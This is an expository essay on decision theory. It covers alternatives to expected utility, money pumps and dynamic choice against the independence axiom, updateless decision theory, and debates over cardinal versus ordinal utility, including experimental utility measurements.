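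The weighted-linear agent above illustrates this. Moving from A to B, or from C to D, shifts one percentage point of probability from $1 million to nothing and ten points from $1 million to $5 million. An expected utility maximiser makes this trade if the utility gain from nothing to $1 million is less than ten times the gain from $1 million to $5 million. In the agent's local utility function, this ratio is about 17 at A, so the agent refuses the trade, and about 3.7 at C, so the agent accepts it. Machina used the general pattern, that agents become more averse to risk as their lotteries improve, to explain the Allais paradox and several other findings together.

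Local utilities are also useful for evaluating large changes. Many tiny shifts in probability can turn any lottery into any other, and if each shift is an improvement by the local utility function at that point, so is the whole change. An agent whose local utility functions all rise with money therefore never chooses a dominated lottery. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion*, which generalises Machina's result, explains that an agent dislikes every mean-preserving increase in spread if and only if its local utility functions are all concave.

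The drawback is that no single utility function works everywhere. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, notes that the local function changes when the risk changes by a large amount, so an economist can't estimate it from small gambles and apply it to big ones. Assuming smoothness also excludes some preferences. Chew and Epstein point out that rank-dependent preferences are not generally smooth in Machina's sense, and Dekel constructs preferences that satisfy betweenness but have no smooth representation. Machina's result concerns the tools of analysis and gives no reason to think that giving up independence is rational.

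### Valuing chances themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, keep the averaging rule but change what has utility. They build on the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which agents assign desirability to propositions, such as "I get $100". Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about chances, such as "the chance that I get $100 is one half". An agent can desire this chance more or less than half as much as it desires the $100, while still averaging over anything it is uncertain about.

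Expected utility theory treats chances as valuable only for what they lead to. It implies that once someone has a prize, how likely they were to get it no longer matters to them. Stefánsson and Bradley consider this a substantive claim about what is worth wanting that consistency alone doesn't require. Many people think, for example, that giving someone a fair chance of a scarce good is worth something even if that person doesn't get it.

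They also dispute Buchak's view that attitudes to risk are neither beliefs nor desires. Buchak describes a desire as something we try to make the world fit. A person who prefers $5 for sure to an even chance of $10 will decline some bets and hedge the bets she already has, which looks like an attempt to make the world fit her attitude to risk.

The approach covers a kind of case that Buchak's theory does not. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, which the agent considers equally likely. Each coin is as likely to land heads as tails, but people will usually pay more for a $10 bet on the fair one. Suppose also that a chance c of winning has desirability √c. The fair coin is certain to give a chance of one half, which has desirability √0.5, or about 0.71. The other coin gives a chance of either 0 or 1, so its expected desirability is 0.5. An agent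 who prefers the fair coin is therefore maximising expected desirability.

If money had constant desirability, however, this agent would pay $7.10 for an even chance of $10. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore let the desirability of money flatten out too, and claim that two curves of this kind can also reproduce the fourfold pattern. They cite median valuations from Kahneman and Tversky for various chances of $100:

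| Chance of $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth as much as | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |

If chances have diminishing desirability, the rise from 95 per cent to certainty adds at most a quarter as much desirability as the rise from 75 to 95 per cent, because it is a quarter of the size. By the table, going from $78 to $100 then adds at most a quarter as much as going from $52 to $78. That is a steep fall for such small sums, and Stefánsson and Bradley themselves criticise expected utility theory for the absurd results of explaining caution about small bets through attitudes to money. The curve for chances could instead steepen near certainty, as in cumulative prospect theory. But the agent would then prefer an even chance of facing either 98 or 100 per cent odds to known odds of 99 per cent, whereas people usually prefer known chances.

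The framework does not require these curves to have any particular shape, and an agent can have different attitudes to chances of money and chances of health. A professional gambler can be neutral about risk in a casino and very cautious about illness. This flexibility answers Armendt's complaint about uniform caution, but it also means that choices about money reveal little about other kinds of choices without further assumptions.

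### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters's programme, ergodicity economics, starts from the fact that the average result across many people can differ from what one person experiences over time. Peters proposes that agents should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time, and argues that this explains caution about risk without appealing to psychology.

Suppose a coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. On average, each toss multiplies wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But someone who gets one head and one tail ends with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original wealth. After 100 tosses, a person who started with $100 has about $13,150 on average, but with 50 heads and 50 tails they have 52 cents. The average is high because a few people win enormous sums, and the chance of finishing with more than $100 is only about 14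 per cent.

If each toss multiplies wealth by a random factor r, the logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of starting wealth plus the sum of the values of log r. Over many tosses, the average of these values settles near its expected value, here ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, which is negative. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth therefore gives the highest long-run growth. In this example, that means exposing only a quarter of one's wealth to each toss. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so 50 heads and 50 tails turn $100 into about $186.

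This is Bernoulli's utility function, with a new argument for it. An agent that ranks lotteries over final wealth by the expected value of log x satisfies independence, so, like any expected utility maximizer, it can't make the Allais choices.

Ergodicity economics is consistent with independence even when its recommendation varies with the setting, though some writers think this variation breaks independence. When gains and losses do not grow with wealth, maximising growth means maximising average wealth, so the agent's utility seems to change from logarithmic to linear. But an agent with logarithmic utility already behaves almost as if its utility were linear when its bets are small. With $10,000, it values an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 at 49 cents, close to the average gain of 50 cents. Even if the agent does use a different function in each setting, it still satisfies independence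 within each. A single utility function can cover both settings if the setting counts as part of the outcome.

The growth argument also doesn't show that every rational agent must have logarithmic utility. Someone who cares only about average wealth after 100 tosses will expose all their wealth to every toss, because that gives an average of $13,150, compared with about $346 for the cautious policy. They will very probably end up poorer, but they are also maximising expected utility, with a different utility function.

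## Can an agent that breaks the independence axiom be exploited?

When decisions come in stages, an agent that violates independence may form a plan and later prefer to abandon it. This can happen in Allais's choice between A and B if the agent learns about its ticket in two steps. It first learns whether it holds one of tickets 12 to 100, which pay $1 million whatever it chooses. If it holds a different ticket, it chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

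Suppose the agent is Rhoda, with w(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. At the start, the plan to take the sure million is worth 1 to her and the plan to gamble is worth 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But if she then learns that she holds one of the first 11 tickets, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would rather gamble. She can foresee this at the start, so she would pay to have the gamble removed. If each dollar up to the first million adds the same utility, she would pay as much as $9,900.

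The weighted-linear agent that made the Allais choices sticks to its plan here, because it values the gamble at 0.867 and the million at 1. It changes its mind with C and D, where tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. It plans to gamble, but prefers the sure million once it learns that it holds one of the first 11 tickets. Any agent with the Allais preferences has this problem in one of the two cases if it considers only what it can still get. Both cases leave it with the same two options, but it planned to take the million in one and the gamble in the other.

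### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive agent takes the next step of the plan it currently likes best, without considering whether it will carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices, working backwards from the last one, and picks the best plan that it will follow. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. The table shows what each kind of Rhoda does if someone offers, before the draw, to remove the gamble for $5,000.

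| Rhoda | What she does | What she gets | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the offer, plans to take the million, gambles if she can | Lottery B | A plan worth 1 to her at the start, in exchange for one worth 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would gamble and pays to remove the gamble | $995,000 for sure | $5,000, whichever ticket she holds |
| Resolute | Declines the offer and takes the million | $1 million for sure | A gamble that she values at 1.65 when she turns it down |

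The naive Rhoda can also lose money for nothing. Suppose the gamble is the default and each switch costs $5,000. She pays to switch to the sure million before the draw, and if she holds one of the first 11 tickets, she pays again to switch back. She ends up with the lottery she started with, minus $5,000 or $10,000. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, points out that a bookie would have to exploit a sophisticated agent differently, because she won't pay to switch back and forth but will pay to avoid information that would change her mind. Buchak agrees that a naive Rhoda is irrational, but defends the other two.

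### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, showed that this conflict between plans and later choices affects every agent that violates independence. The theorem uses two conditions: the agent carries out its plans, and at every point it chooses based only on what is still possible. Decision theorists call the second condition consequentialism, though it is not the ethical theory of that name.

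Suppose an agent will choose between L and M if a chance event with probability p occurs, and will get N otherwise. Choosing a plan at the start means choosing between pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N. If the event occurs, N is no longer possible, so the agent must choose as if it had only ever faced the choice between L and M. If it also carries out its plan, it must prefer the first mixture exactly when it prefers L to M, which is what the independence axiom requires. Adding continuity gives expected utility.

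The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the result as a choice between being inconsistent and being non-consequentialist over time. The resolute Rhoda is not a consequentialist, because she turns down the gamble on account of 89 tickets she now knows she doesn't hold. The sophisticated Rhoda considers only what is still possible, but what she gets depends on when she has to choose. She would get A if she chose between A and B before the draw, but she gets B if she must choose afterwards and nobody will remove the gamble.

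The online essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* makes the related claim stated in its title. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no wish to change how it will choose later, so Rhoda is not reflectively stable when she pays to bind herself. The essay's definition of a consequentialist requires only that the lotteries on offer determine how likely the agent is to take each action, so even an agent that always picks the option with an expected value closest to 12 would qualify. But a resolute agent is not a consequentialist in this sense, because its choices also depend on lotteries that are no longer on offer.

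### Money pumps for agents that look ahead

Foresight does not protect an agent from every money pump. The pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) work even though the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. One has the same structure as Rhoda's payment of $5,000. It exploits an agent that prefers the gamble to the million, but prefers a lottery containing the million to the same lottery with the gamble in its place.

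The Allais choices alone don't show that an agent has both of these preferences, as the weighted-linear agent illustrates. Gustafsson therefore gives another pump, which needs only the preferences for A over B and for D over C. Suppose Rhoda holds a ticket that gives her lottery C if a coin lands heads and lottery B if it lands tails. After the toss, she can pay $5,000 to swap C for D, or B for A. She will accept either swap. But consider her position before the toss:

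| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of B or C | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Even chance of A or D | 45% | 50% | 5% |

The swaps would leave her chances as they were and cost her $5,000. So if someone offers to cancel the swaps for $2,000 before the toss, she pays. She ends up with her original ticket but is $2,000 poorer, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

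The argument relies on Rhoda preferring a lottery to the same lottery with every prize reduced, and Buchak accepts a stronger principle. A defender of the Allais choices must therefore reject a different premise. They could deny that a rational agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, that its choices should depend only on what is still possible, or that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept.

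On the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knew what offers were coming and still paid for something it could have kept for free. The sophisticated Rhoda meets this definition, so sophisticated agents are not immune to money pumps, although theorists sometimes describe them as immune because they never reverse a trade halfway through. Rhoda's defenders have to argue that, in the relevant sense, she could not have kept for free what she paid for.

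### Refusing free information

An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information, because it expects to choose at least as well with it as without it. Wakker showed in 1988 that agents who violate independence may refuse it. Suppose Rhoda is choosing between A and B, and someone offers to tell her first whether she holds one of tickets 12 to 100. If she learns that she doesn't, she will choose B, although she now prefers A. So the sophisticated Rhoda would rather not know, and would pay up to $9,900 to stay ignorant.

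In a version by Briggs that Buchak discusses, the information comes with a small reward, say $1,000. Adding $1,000 to B leaves it worth less to Rhoda than A, so she still refuses to listen and takes A. But she could have listened, taken the $1,000 and chosen A anyway. That strategy dominates hers, because it leaves her $1,000 better off whichever ticket she holds.

Buchak replies that the better strategy is not available to a sophisticated agent, because Rhoda cannot choose what she will do after listening until she has listened, and by then she can choose A but doesn't want to. Briggs answers that a strategy can be available even if it is not available at any single time, since Rhoda could take each of its steps.

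Buchak thinks the answer depends on what an agent is. On one view, a person is a series of selves, each of which forms its own preferences. Rhoda can influence her later self with rewards or by removing options, as she could influence a friend, but she cannot choose for her, so she has a reason to be sophisticated. The earlier and later Rhodas are then like two players in a game, each doing the best she can given what the other will do. The result is worse for both than another they could have reached together. Most game theorists would call this unfortunate, but would not say that either player had been irrational. On the other view, the agent is the whole person over time, who can choose entire plans. She then has no reason to treat her future choices as fixed, and should be resolute.

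Buchak admits that this defence has a drawback, because her theory rules out combining sophisticated choice with the view that it is irrational to follow a dominated strategy over time. She doubts that the two are compatible anyway. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) supports her by arguing that rationality in action is a local requirement. If each choice is rational when the agent makes it, being exploitable over the whole series need not prove that the agent is irrational.

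This position is consistent, but it accepts that the sophisticated Rhoda pays $5,000 to stop herself from doing something nobody is making her do. Most people would think something has gone wrong, even if they can't say when it happened. Buchak herself suggests that resolute choice may be the better option for anyone who thinks a person's selves are more united than a group of people.

### Sticking to the plan

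The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). No series of foreseen offers can exploit a resolute agent, because the agent compares whole plans at the start and never picks one that is worse in every case than another. McClennen also compares the problem to cooperation between people. Two people can agree on a joint plan and each do their part, although each would gain by defecting, and one person's earlier and later selves can do the same. According to Buchak, the philosopher David Gauthier thinks the two cases differ, because other people's concerns always matter but one's own past concerns can stop mattering. Gauthier thinks agents should be resolute only where sophisticated choice gives a worse result.

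Gustafsson objects to resolute choice with a dilemma. If Rhoda still prefers the gamble when the time comes to take the million, she acts against her own preferences, which seems irrational in a theory about taking suitable means to one's ends. If she no longer prefers it, she has escaped the pump by changing her preferences, which does nothing to defend the ones she had. *Money Pump with Foresight* likewise accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute.

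Machina had offered a way around this dilemma in 1989 by rejecting the assumption that an agent should ignore risks it has already borne. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss. The son then asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright. She refuses, because he has had his chance. She wanted a single fair toss all along, so she isn't forcing herself to keep to a plan. In the same way, Rhoda may prefer the sure million after the draw because she remembers the risks that led up to it.

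The mother's refusal is reasonable, but an expected utility maximiser could refuse too, because giving the treat to the winner of a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to a favourite. Lottery tickets give less reason to care about the past. Imagine two people with Rhoda's utilities and weights, each choosing between $1 million and the gamble. Holding one of tickets 12 to 100 would have won the first person $1 million and the second person nothing. According to Machina's account, the first should take the million and the second should gamble, although they have the same wealth, options and beliefs about what will happen next. It is hard to see what the first person gains by treating tickets she doesn't hold as a reason for caution.

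### Bets that arrive one at a time

Joyce raises a related objection with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together leave an agent worse off however things turn out. Buchak presents Joyce's example, in which Jacob's utility equals money and his weighting function is w(p) = p². A bookie offers Jacob a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Jacob values the bet at 0.3², or 9 cents, and declines. Another bookie then offers him 50 cents to take the other side and pay $1 if the event occurs. Jacob would want at least 51 cents for this, so he declines again. If he had accepted both offers, the $1 payments would have cancelled out and he would have gained 40 cents for certain.

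Buchak replies that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should compare all his plans instead of judging each bet as if it were the only one. Taking just one bet is worth −1 cent to him, taking neither is worth nothing, and taking both is worth 40 cents. So he takes the first bet, planning to take the second as well. He needs no special resolve to follow through, because once he holds the first bet, the second obligation costs him only 9 cents and he is glad to accept 50 for it.

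Joyce also objects that if Jacob has already declined the first bet, he has no reason to lower his price for the second. Buchak agrees, but says that Jacob would decline the first bet only if he didn't know about the second. In that case he misses a sure gain, but he never knowingly turns it down. This seems right, and an expected utility maximiser with a curved utility function can miss a sure gain in the same way. Still, Jacob has to know what he owns and what he will be offered before he can put a price on even a small bet.

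Briggs makes a similar point about the effort of deciding. Suppose you are considering a frozen yoghurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping, which may contain an additive. An expected utility maximiser can replace all the cursed yoghurts with their average utility, and do the same for the uncursed ones. As with the Allais prizes, Rhoda can't always do this safely.

Buchak answers that Rhoda can still simplify the problem if she groups possibilities that are next to one another in rank. In Briggs's example, every cursed yoghurt is worse than every uncursed one, so Rhoda can think about the two groups separately. She can't separate yoghurts with toppings from those without, because their ranks are mixed. Even when she can group possibilities, she has to keep track of how the group ranks against the rest. Suppose a lottery has three equally likely prizes, two of which are $10 and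 $20. Rhoda can replace that pair with $13.75 without changing the lottery's value if the third prize is better than both, but she has to use $12.50 if it is worse than both.

### Long series of choices

Jacob avoids Joyce's Dutch book if he follows the advice to consider all his choices together, as resolute agents do when they choose a plan at the start. But Thoma's argument about the long run shows that considering choices together can remove much of the caution that Buchak's theory was supposed to permit.

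Consider again the coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, with utility equal to money. Rhoda refuses a single toss, but if she knows that she will be offered many and chooses one plan for all of them, what matters is the total. Rhoda values any gamble at the average of the worse of two results, and for a large number of tosses n, this is close to

5n − 59√n.

The first part is the average gain, and the second is what she subtracts for risk. With more tosses, the average gain grows faster than the subtraction. She values 100 tosses at about −$90 and refuses them. She values 1,000 tosses at about $3,100, or more than $3 a toss, and accepts them. She values 10,000 tosses at about $4.40 a toss, close to the $5 a toss they would be worth to someone who maximised average winnings.

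The result requires the bets to be fairly independent and their payoffs to be added together. Rhoda can remain cautious about a choice whose stakes exceed everything else in her life. She can also remain cautious if each bet multiplies her wealth, because the spread of results then grows along with the average. For ordinary decisions about money, though, Buchak's defence against exploitation conflicts with her defence of caution, because the more choices Rhoda combines into one plan, the harder she is to exploit and the more she behaves like an expected utility maximiser.

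### Commitment and updateless decision theory

Some critics of expected utility theory conclude that dropping independence does no harm to an agent that commits to its plans. Hammond derives independence from two conditions, one of which is that the agent carries out its plans. The critics argue that this condition alone prevents a money pump, so an agent can give up the other condition, and independence with it. They compare independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering consistent geometries without it.

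These critics find support in updateless decision theory, which was proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have been best before it observed anything, rather than choosing the best action given what it has observed. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation.

The theory was designed for cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. He is very good at predicting this. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so a traveller who looks only at what is still possible won't pay, and the driver leaves her behind. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and would give almost everything she has for a device that forced her to pay. An updateless traveller pays the $100 because the policy of paying gets her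 out of the desert.

The critics argue that an updateless agent breaks independence, because the value of what it does after one observation depends on what it would have done after another. But the agent can rank its policies by expected utility, and its ranking of lotteries then satisfies independence. The traveller prefers a policy that gives her a high chance of surviving with $100 less to one that gives her a high chance of dying, and she doesn't need to weight probabilities nonlinearly to do so. She does give up the condition that choices should depend only on what is still possible. Giving up that condition lets an agent violate independence without being exploited, but gives it no reason to do so. An expected utility maximiser can commit to its plans just as well.

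Defenders of commitment also answer Gustafsson's dilemma. They say that a committed agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, so the agent neither acts against its preferences nor changes them when it carries out its plan. This view is close to Machina's and has the same drawback, which is that the agent's choices must depend on things that can no longer happen.

A committed agent must also choose when to fix its plan. A puzzle has a set starting point, but someone who encounters the Allais problem midway through life has already faced many other risks. If Rhoda plans only from the moment she sees the tickets, she needs a reason to start there, since starting a few minutes later, after the draw, would make her choose the gamble. If she plans from much earlier, her plan covers many more risks, and Thoma's argument suggests that she will then choose much as expected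 utility theory recommends.

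## Does utility measure how much things matter, or only their order?

Buchak describes Rhoda as someone who values each prize to some degree and is also cautious. That description makes sense only if her utilities measure something besides her choices between gambles, such as how much each prize matters to her. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether utility measures any such thing.

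### From Bernoulli to the ordinalists

Bernoulli assumed that utility measures how much a gain matters to the person who receives it, so he could say that a ducat generally gives a poor man more utility than a rich man. In the 1870s, the economists William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras based their theories of value on utility. Most histories call them cardinalists, but Moscati argues in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* that they were not cardinalists in today's sense, because they had a stricter, classical idea of measurement. They thought that measuring something meant counting the units it contains, as with length, so a scale with an arbitrary zero would not have been enough.

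Early in the twentieth century, Pareto found that economists could explain what people buy without measuring utility. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread at $1 each, and her utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. She does best with five of each. The square and the logarithm of that product are also highest at that point, so her purchases can't show which of the three is her real utility. If she already has five loaves, each further apple adds the same utility on the first scale, more and more on the squared scale, and less and less on the logarithmic one. The old law that each unit of a good adds less utility than the last therefore has no meaning if her purchases are the only evidence.

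John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on rankings alone in 1934, and ordinalism became the orthodox view. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide ordinalism into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices reveal only that ranking. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. A person might prefer hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than she prefers tea to herbal tea, and a utility function could represent both that comparison and her ranking of the four drinks.

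Pareto noticed that a consumer may know which of two changes would please him more, but he set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. The economist Oskar Lange took them up again in 1934, and two years later the mathematician Franz Alt supplied the proof that Lange's argument lacked. Allen objected that no choice could express such a comparison, so it had to rest on introspection. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces today's notion of cardinal utility to these discussions, which places its origin during the ordinal revolution rather than before it.

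### What the 1944 theorem measures

Von Neumann and Morgenstern then derived a cardinal scale from preferences between lotteries, and many economists thought this had revived the older idea of utility. But any formula that always rises with expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order as expected utility does. The table shows two such formulas for the traveller who likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and for lotteries L and M, which she compared earlier.

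| Value of a lottery | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| exp(EU) | 1 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| exp(3 × EU) | 1 | 9.49 | 20.09 | 6.05 | 7.03 |

All three rows describe the same traveller, who prefers M to L and would make the same choice between any other two lotteries in every row. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as large as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff in the first row, but smaller than it in the last. In the first row, a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values. In the other two, it is the product of those values, each raised to the power of its outcome's probability. For L in the second row, this gives 2.12^0.8 × 1^0.2, or 1.82.

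So the utilities are fixed, except for the choice of zero and unit, only after we decide that a lottery's value must be an average. Baccelli and Mongin call such utilities relatively cardinal. Utilities would be absolutely cardinal if their spacing did not depend on the form of the representation. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* generalizes the point by pairing each kind of mean, such as the arithmetic or the harmonic, with its own utility scale for the same preferences.

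The economist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the new kind of measurable utility from the classical one in 1954. Four years later William Baumol, in a passage quoted by Econlib, promised to show that in the older economists' sense the new index was "just an ordinal measure". He was right that the index does not measure strength of preference, but it carries more information than a ranking of the outcomes, because it also determines how the agent ranks every lottery over them. Quiggin (2002) writes in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinality of their utilities had any normative significance, and that Savage warned against confusing these utilities with utility in situations without risk.

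The confusion is easy to fall into, because the new scale allows arithmetic with differences. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), and so u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

It doesn't follow that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z, because, as R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957, none of the axioms concerns strength of preference. Take the person who chose coffee over a coin flip between tea and milk. Suppose the strength of her desire is 0 for milk, 0.45 for coffee and 1 for tea, and she chooses between lotteries by maximising the average of the square roots of these strengths. Coffee then has a utility of √0.45, or about 0.67, and the coin flip has a utility of 0.5. She obeys all four axioms and chooses the coffee, although she prefers tea to coffee more strongly than she prefers coffee to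 milk. Ruling out such a case requires a further axiom that ties strength of preference to choices under risk, and that axiom would need its own defence.

### Curved utility or weighted probabilities?

If agents can weight probabilities, their caution may come from their utility function or from their weighting. Suppose one agent has utility √x for x dollars and doesn't weight probabilities, while another has utility x and the weighting function w(p) = p². A gamble that pays $x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a value of p√x for the first agent and p²x for the second. Since p²x is the square of p√x, the two agents rank all such gambles the same way. For example, both are indifferent between an even chance of $100 and a certain $25.

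They differ when a gamble has two prizes. For an even chance of $64 or $100, their certainty equivalents are

(½ × √64 + ½ × √100)² = 9² = 81 for the first agent, and

64 + (½)² × (100 − 64) = 64 + 9 = 73 for the second.

An economist who assumed expected utility and saw only single-prize gambles would conclude that both agents had the utility function √x, and would wrongly predict that the second would pay up to $81 for the two-prize gamble. The second agent's choice about that gamble would expose the error, but concluding that the agent's utility is linear also requires using the rank-dependent formula to divide the agent's caution between utility and weights.

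Allais thought that each sum of money has a psychological value for a person that doesn't depend on how she chooses between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as a psychological realist, someone who holds that utility corresponds to a real quantity such as strength of desire. He also thought that a person comparing gambles may reasonably consider how spread out the values of the outcomes are, as well as their average. If the values of $64 and $100 are settled independently of gambles, then the rule that an even chance of either is worth the average of their values could be false, and Allais thought it was.

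Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility as whatever people average. That definition avoids this objection, but it implies that a person who makes the Allais choices has no utilities. Allais could say that she has utilities but doesn't average them.

One can also state expected utility theory as a claim about strength of preference. Perea (2025), in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*, considers someone who has a preference between her options for every belief she might hold. The central assumption is that the strength of her preference between two options varies linearly with her belief. For example, each extra percentage point in the chance of rain must strengthen her preference for taking an umbrella by the same amount. Perea shows that if no option is weakly dominated, expected utility can represent the person's preferences if and only if they satisfy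 axioms built on this assumption. Someone who thinks the last percentage point before certainty matters more than the others will reject the assumption, just as Allais rejected averaging.

### Measuring utility without gambles

The most direct alternative is to compare differences. The agent judges whether the improvement from x to w is at least as large as the improvement from z to y, and we look for a utility function such that this is true exactly when

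u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Alt gave conditions under which such a function exists and is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The judgements must form a consistent ranking. If each of two successive steps is at least as large as its counterpart, the combined step must be at least as large as the combined counterpart. If going from x to w is a larger improvement than some other step, going back from w to x must be a larger loss than reversing that other step. With enough options, one can find an option halfway between two others and then halve each interval again, as one might mark a ruler.

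In 1955 the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed ways to get these comparisons from choices instead of introspection. In one, a woman who owns a toaster and a waxer chooses between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. Her choice is evidence of which trade she considers the greater improvement. In another, the experimenter asks how much she would pay for each trade, but this works only if money matters equally to her whichever appliances she owns. If both trades would leave her worse off, the experimenter must either make her choose one or infer the answer from the reverse trades.

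Baccelli and Mongin conclude that such choices can carry information about strength of preference, because the axioms are about comparisons of differences from the start. This answers Allen's objection in principle, but Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiments that had tried the method. The scale is also only relatively cardinal. If u satisfies the rule above, then v = exp(u) represents the same judgements by ratios, with v(w)/v(x) ≥ v(y)/v(z). Three options with equal steps between them could have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, or of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The agent does judge the steps to be equal, but we choose whether to represent that judgement with equal differences or equal ratios.

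Another way to measure how much things matter uses just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. Someone may be unable to tell a cup of tea with 10 grams of sugar from one with 11, or 11 from 12, and still clearly prefer 10 to 12. Her indifference is then not transitive, which breaks an axiom of expected utility theory. Armstrong (1951), in *Utility and the theory of welfare*, concluded from such cases that two things can contribute unequally to a person's welfare even when she is indifferent between them, and proposed basing a theory of welfare on perceptible preferences. If we count each barely perceptible improvement as one unit, the number of units between two options measures how far apart they are. Allais also related utility to just noticeable differences, according to the history of the subject in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*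 (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007).

This measure works only if every barely perceptible step matters equally. But a trained taster can distinguish more levels of sweetness than other people without necessarily caring more about sugar. The same problem arises within one person, who may notice tiny changes in a radio's volume but only large changes in a car's safety.

Choice frequencies provide a third kind of scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that how much an option appeals to someone varies from moment to moment along a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever option appeals more at the time. The further apart the centres of two curves, the more consistent the choices. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula in 1952:

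P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)),

where v is a positive number for each option. If u is the logarithm of v, then u(A) − u(B) is the logarithm of the odds that the person chooses A. Someone who picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, should pick A over C nine times in ten, since the odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. Thurstone's model predicts about 91 per cent if all the curves are independent and equally wide. Researchers have fitted models of this kind to the choices of language models as well as people.

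Savage sent Luce a counterexample in a letter. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly preferring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly preferring the bicycle. But he never hesitates between the two bicycles. If he chooses the option he slightly prefers 55 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only about 60 per cent of the time. His choices are much more consistent than that because the bicycles are easy to compare, not because the gap in value is large.

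Choice frequencies are also uninformative when the choice is obvious. Nearly everyone will always take $2 over $1 and $1,000 over $1, although the second difference matters far more. Baccelli and Mongin add that these models were designed for people who lack a stable ranking or make errors in following one, and they find it strange to credit such people with a ranking of differences. The scale can be a good summary of how consistently someone chooses, but treating it as a measure of how much things matter requires further support.

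### Do gambles and direct judgements agree?

Abdellaoui and colleagues compared utilities from gambles with direct judgements of strength of preference. They individually interviewed 50 students at a French university and excluded three who seemed not to understand the instructions. The students considered sums of 5,000 French francs or more (a dollar was worth about six francs), and their choices were hypothetical.

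The experimenters first used a method that works whatever weights people give to probabilities. They looked for an amount t₁ that would make a student indifferent between

a one-third chance of t₁, and otherwise 1,000 francs, and

a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000.

A one-third chance of getting t₁ instead of 5,000 francs then exactly makes up for getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000 otherwise. They then replaced 5,000 with t₁, found a larger amount t₂ that restored indifference, and repeated this up to t₆. Each step makes up for the same loss at the same probabilities, so the steps are all equal in utility under both expected utility and rank-dependent utility.

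For the direct judgements, students named the amount that would improve on t₁ as much as t₁ improved on 5,000, then continued with higher amounts, each an equal improvement on the one before. These questions involved no risk or choice. The table gives the average answers in francs.

| Utility | From gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
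| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows agree by design. In every later row the direct judgement is higher, by up to 12 per cent, but none of the differences is statistically significant. In both columns the steps widen as the sums grow, so an extra franc adds less utility to a larger sum.

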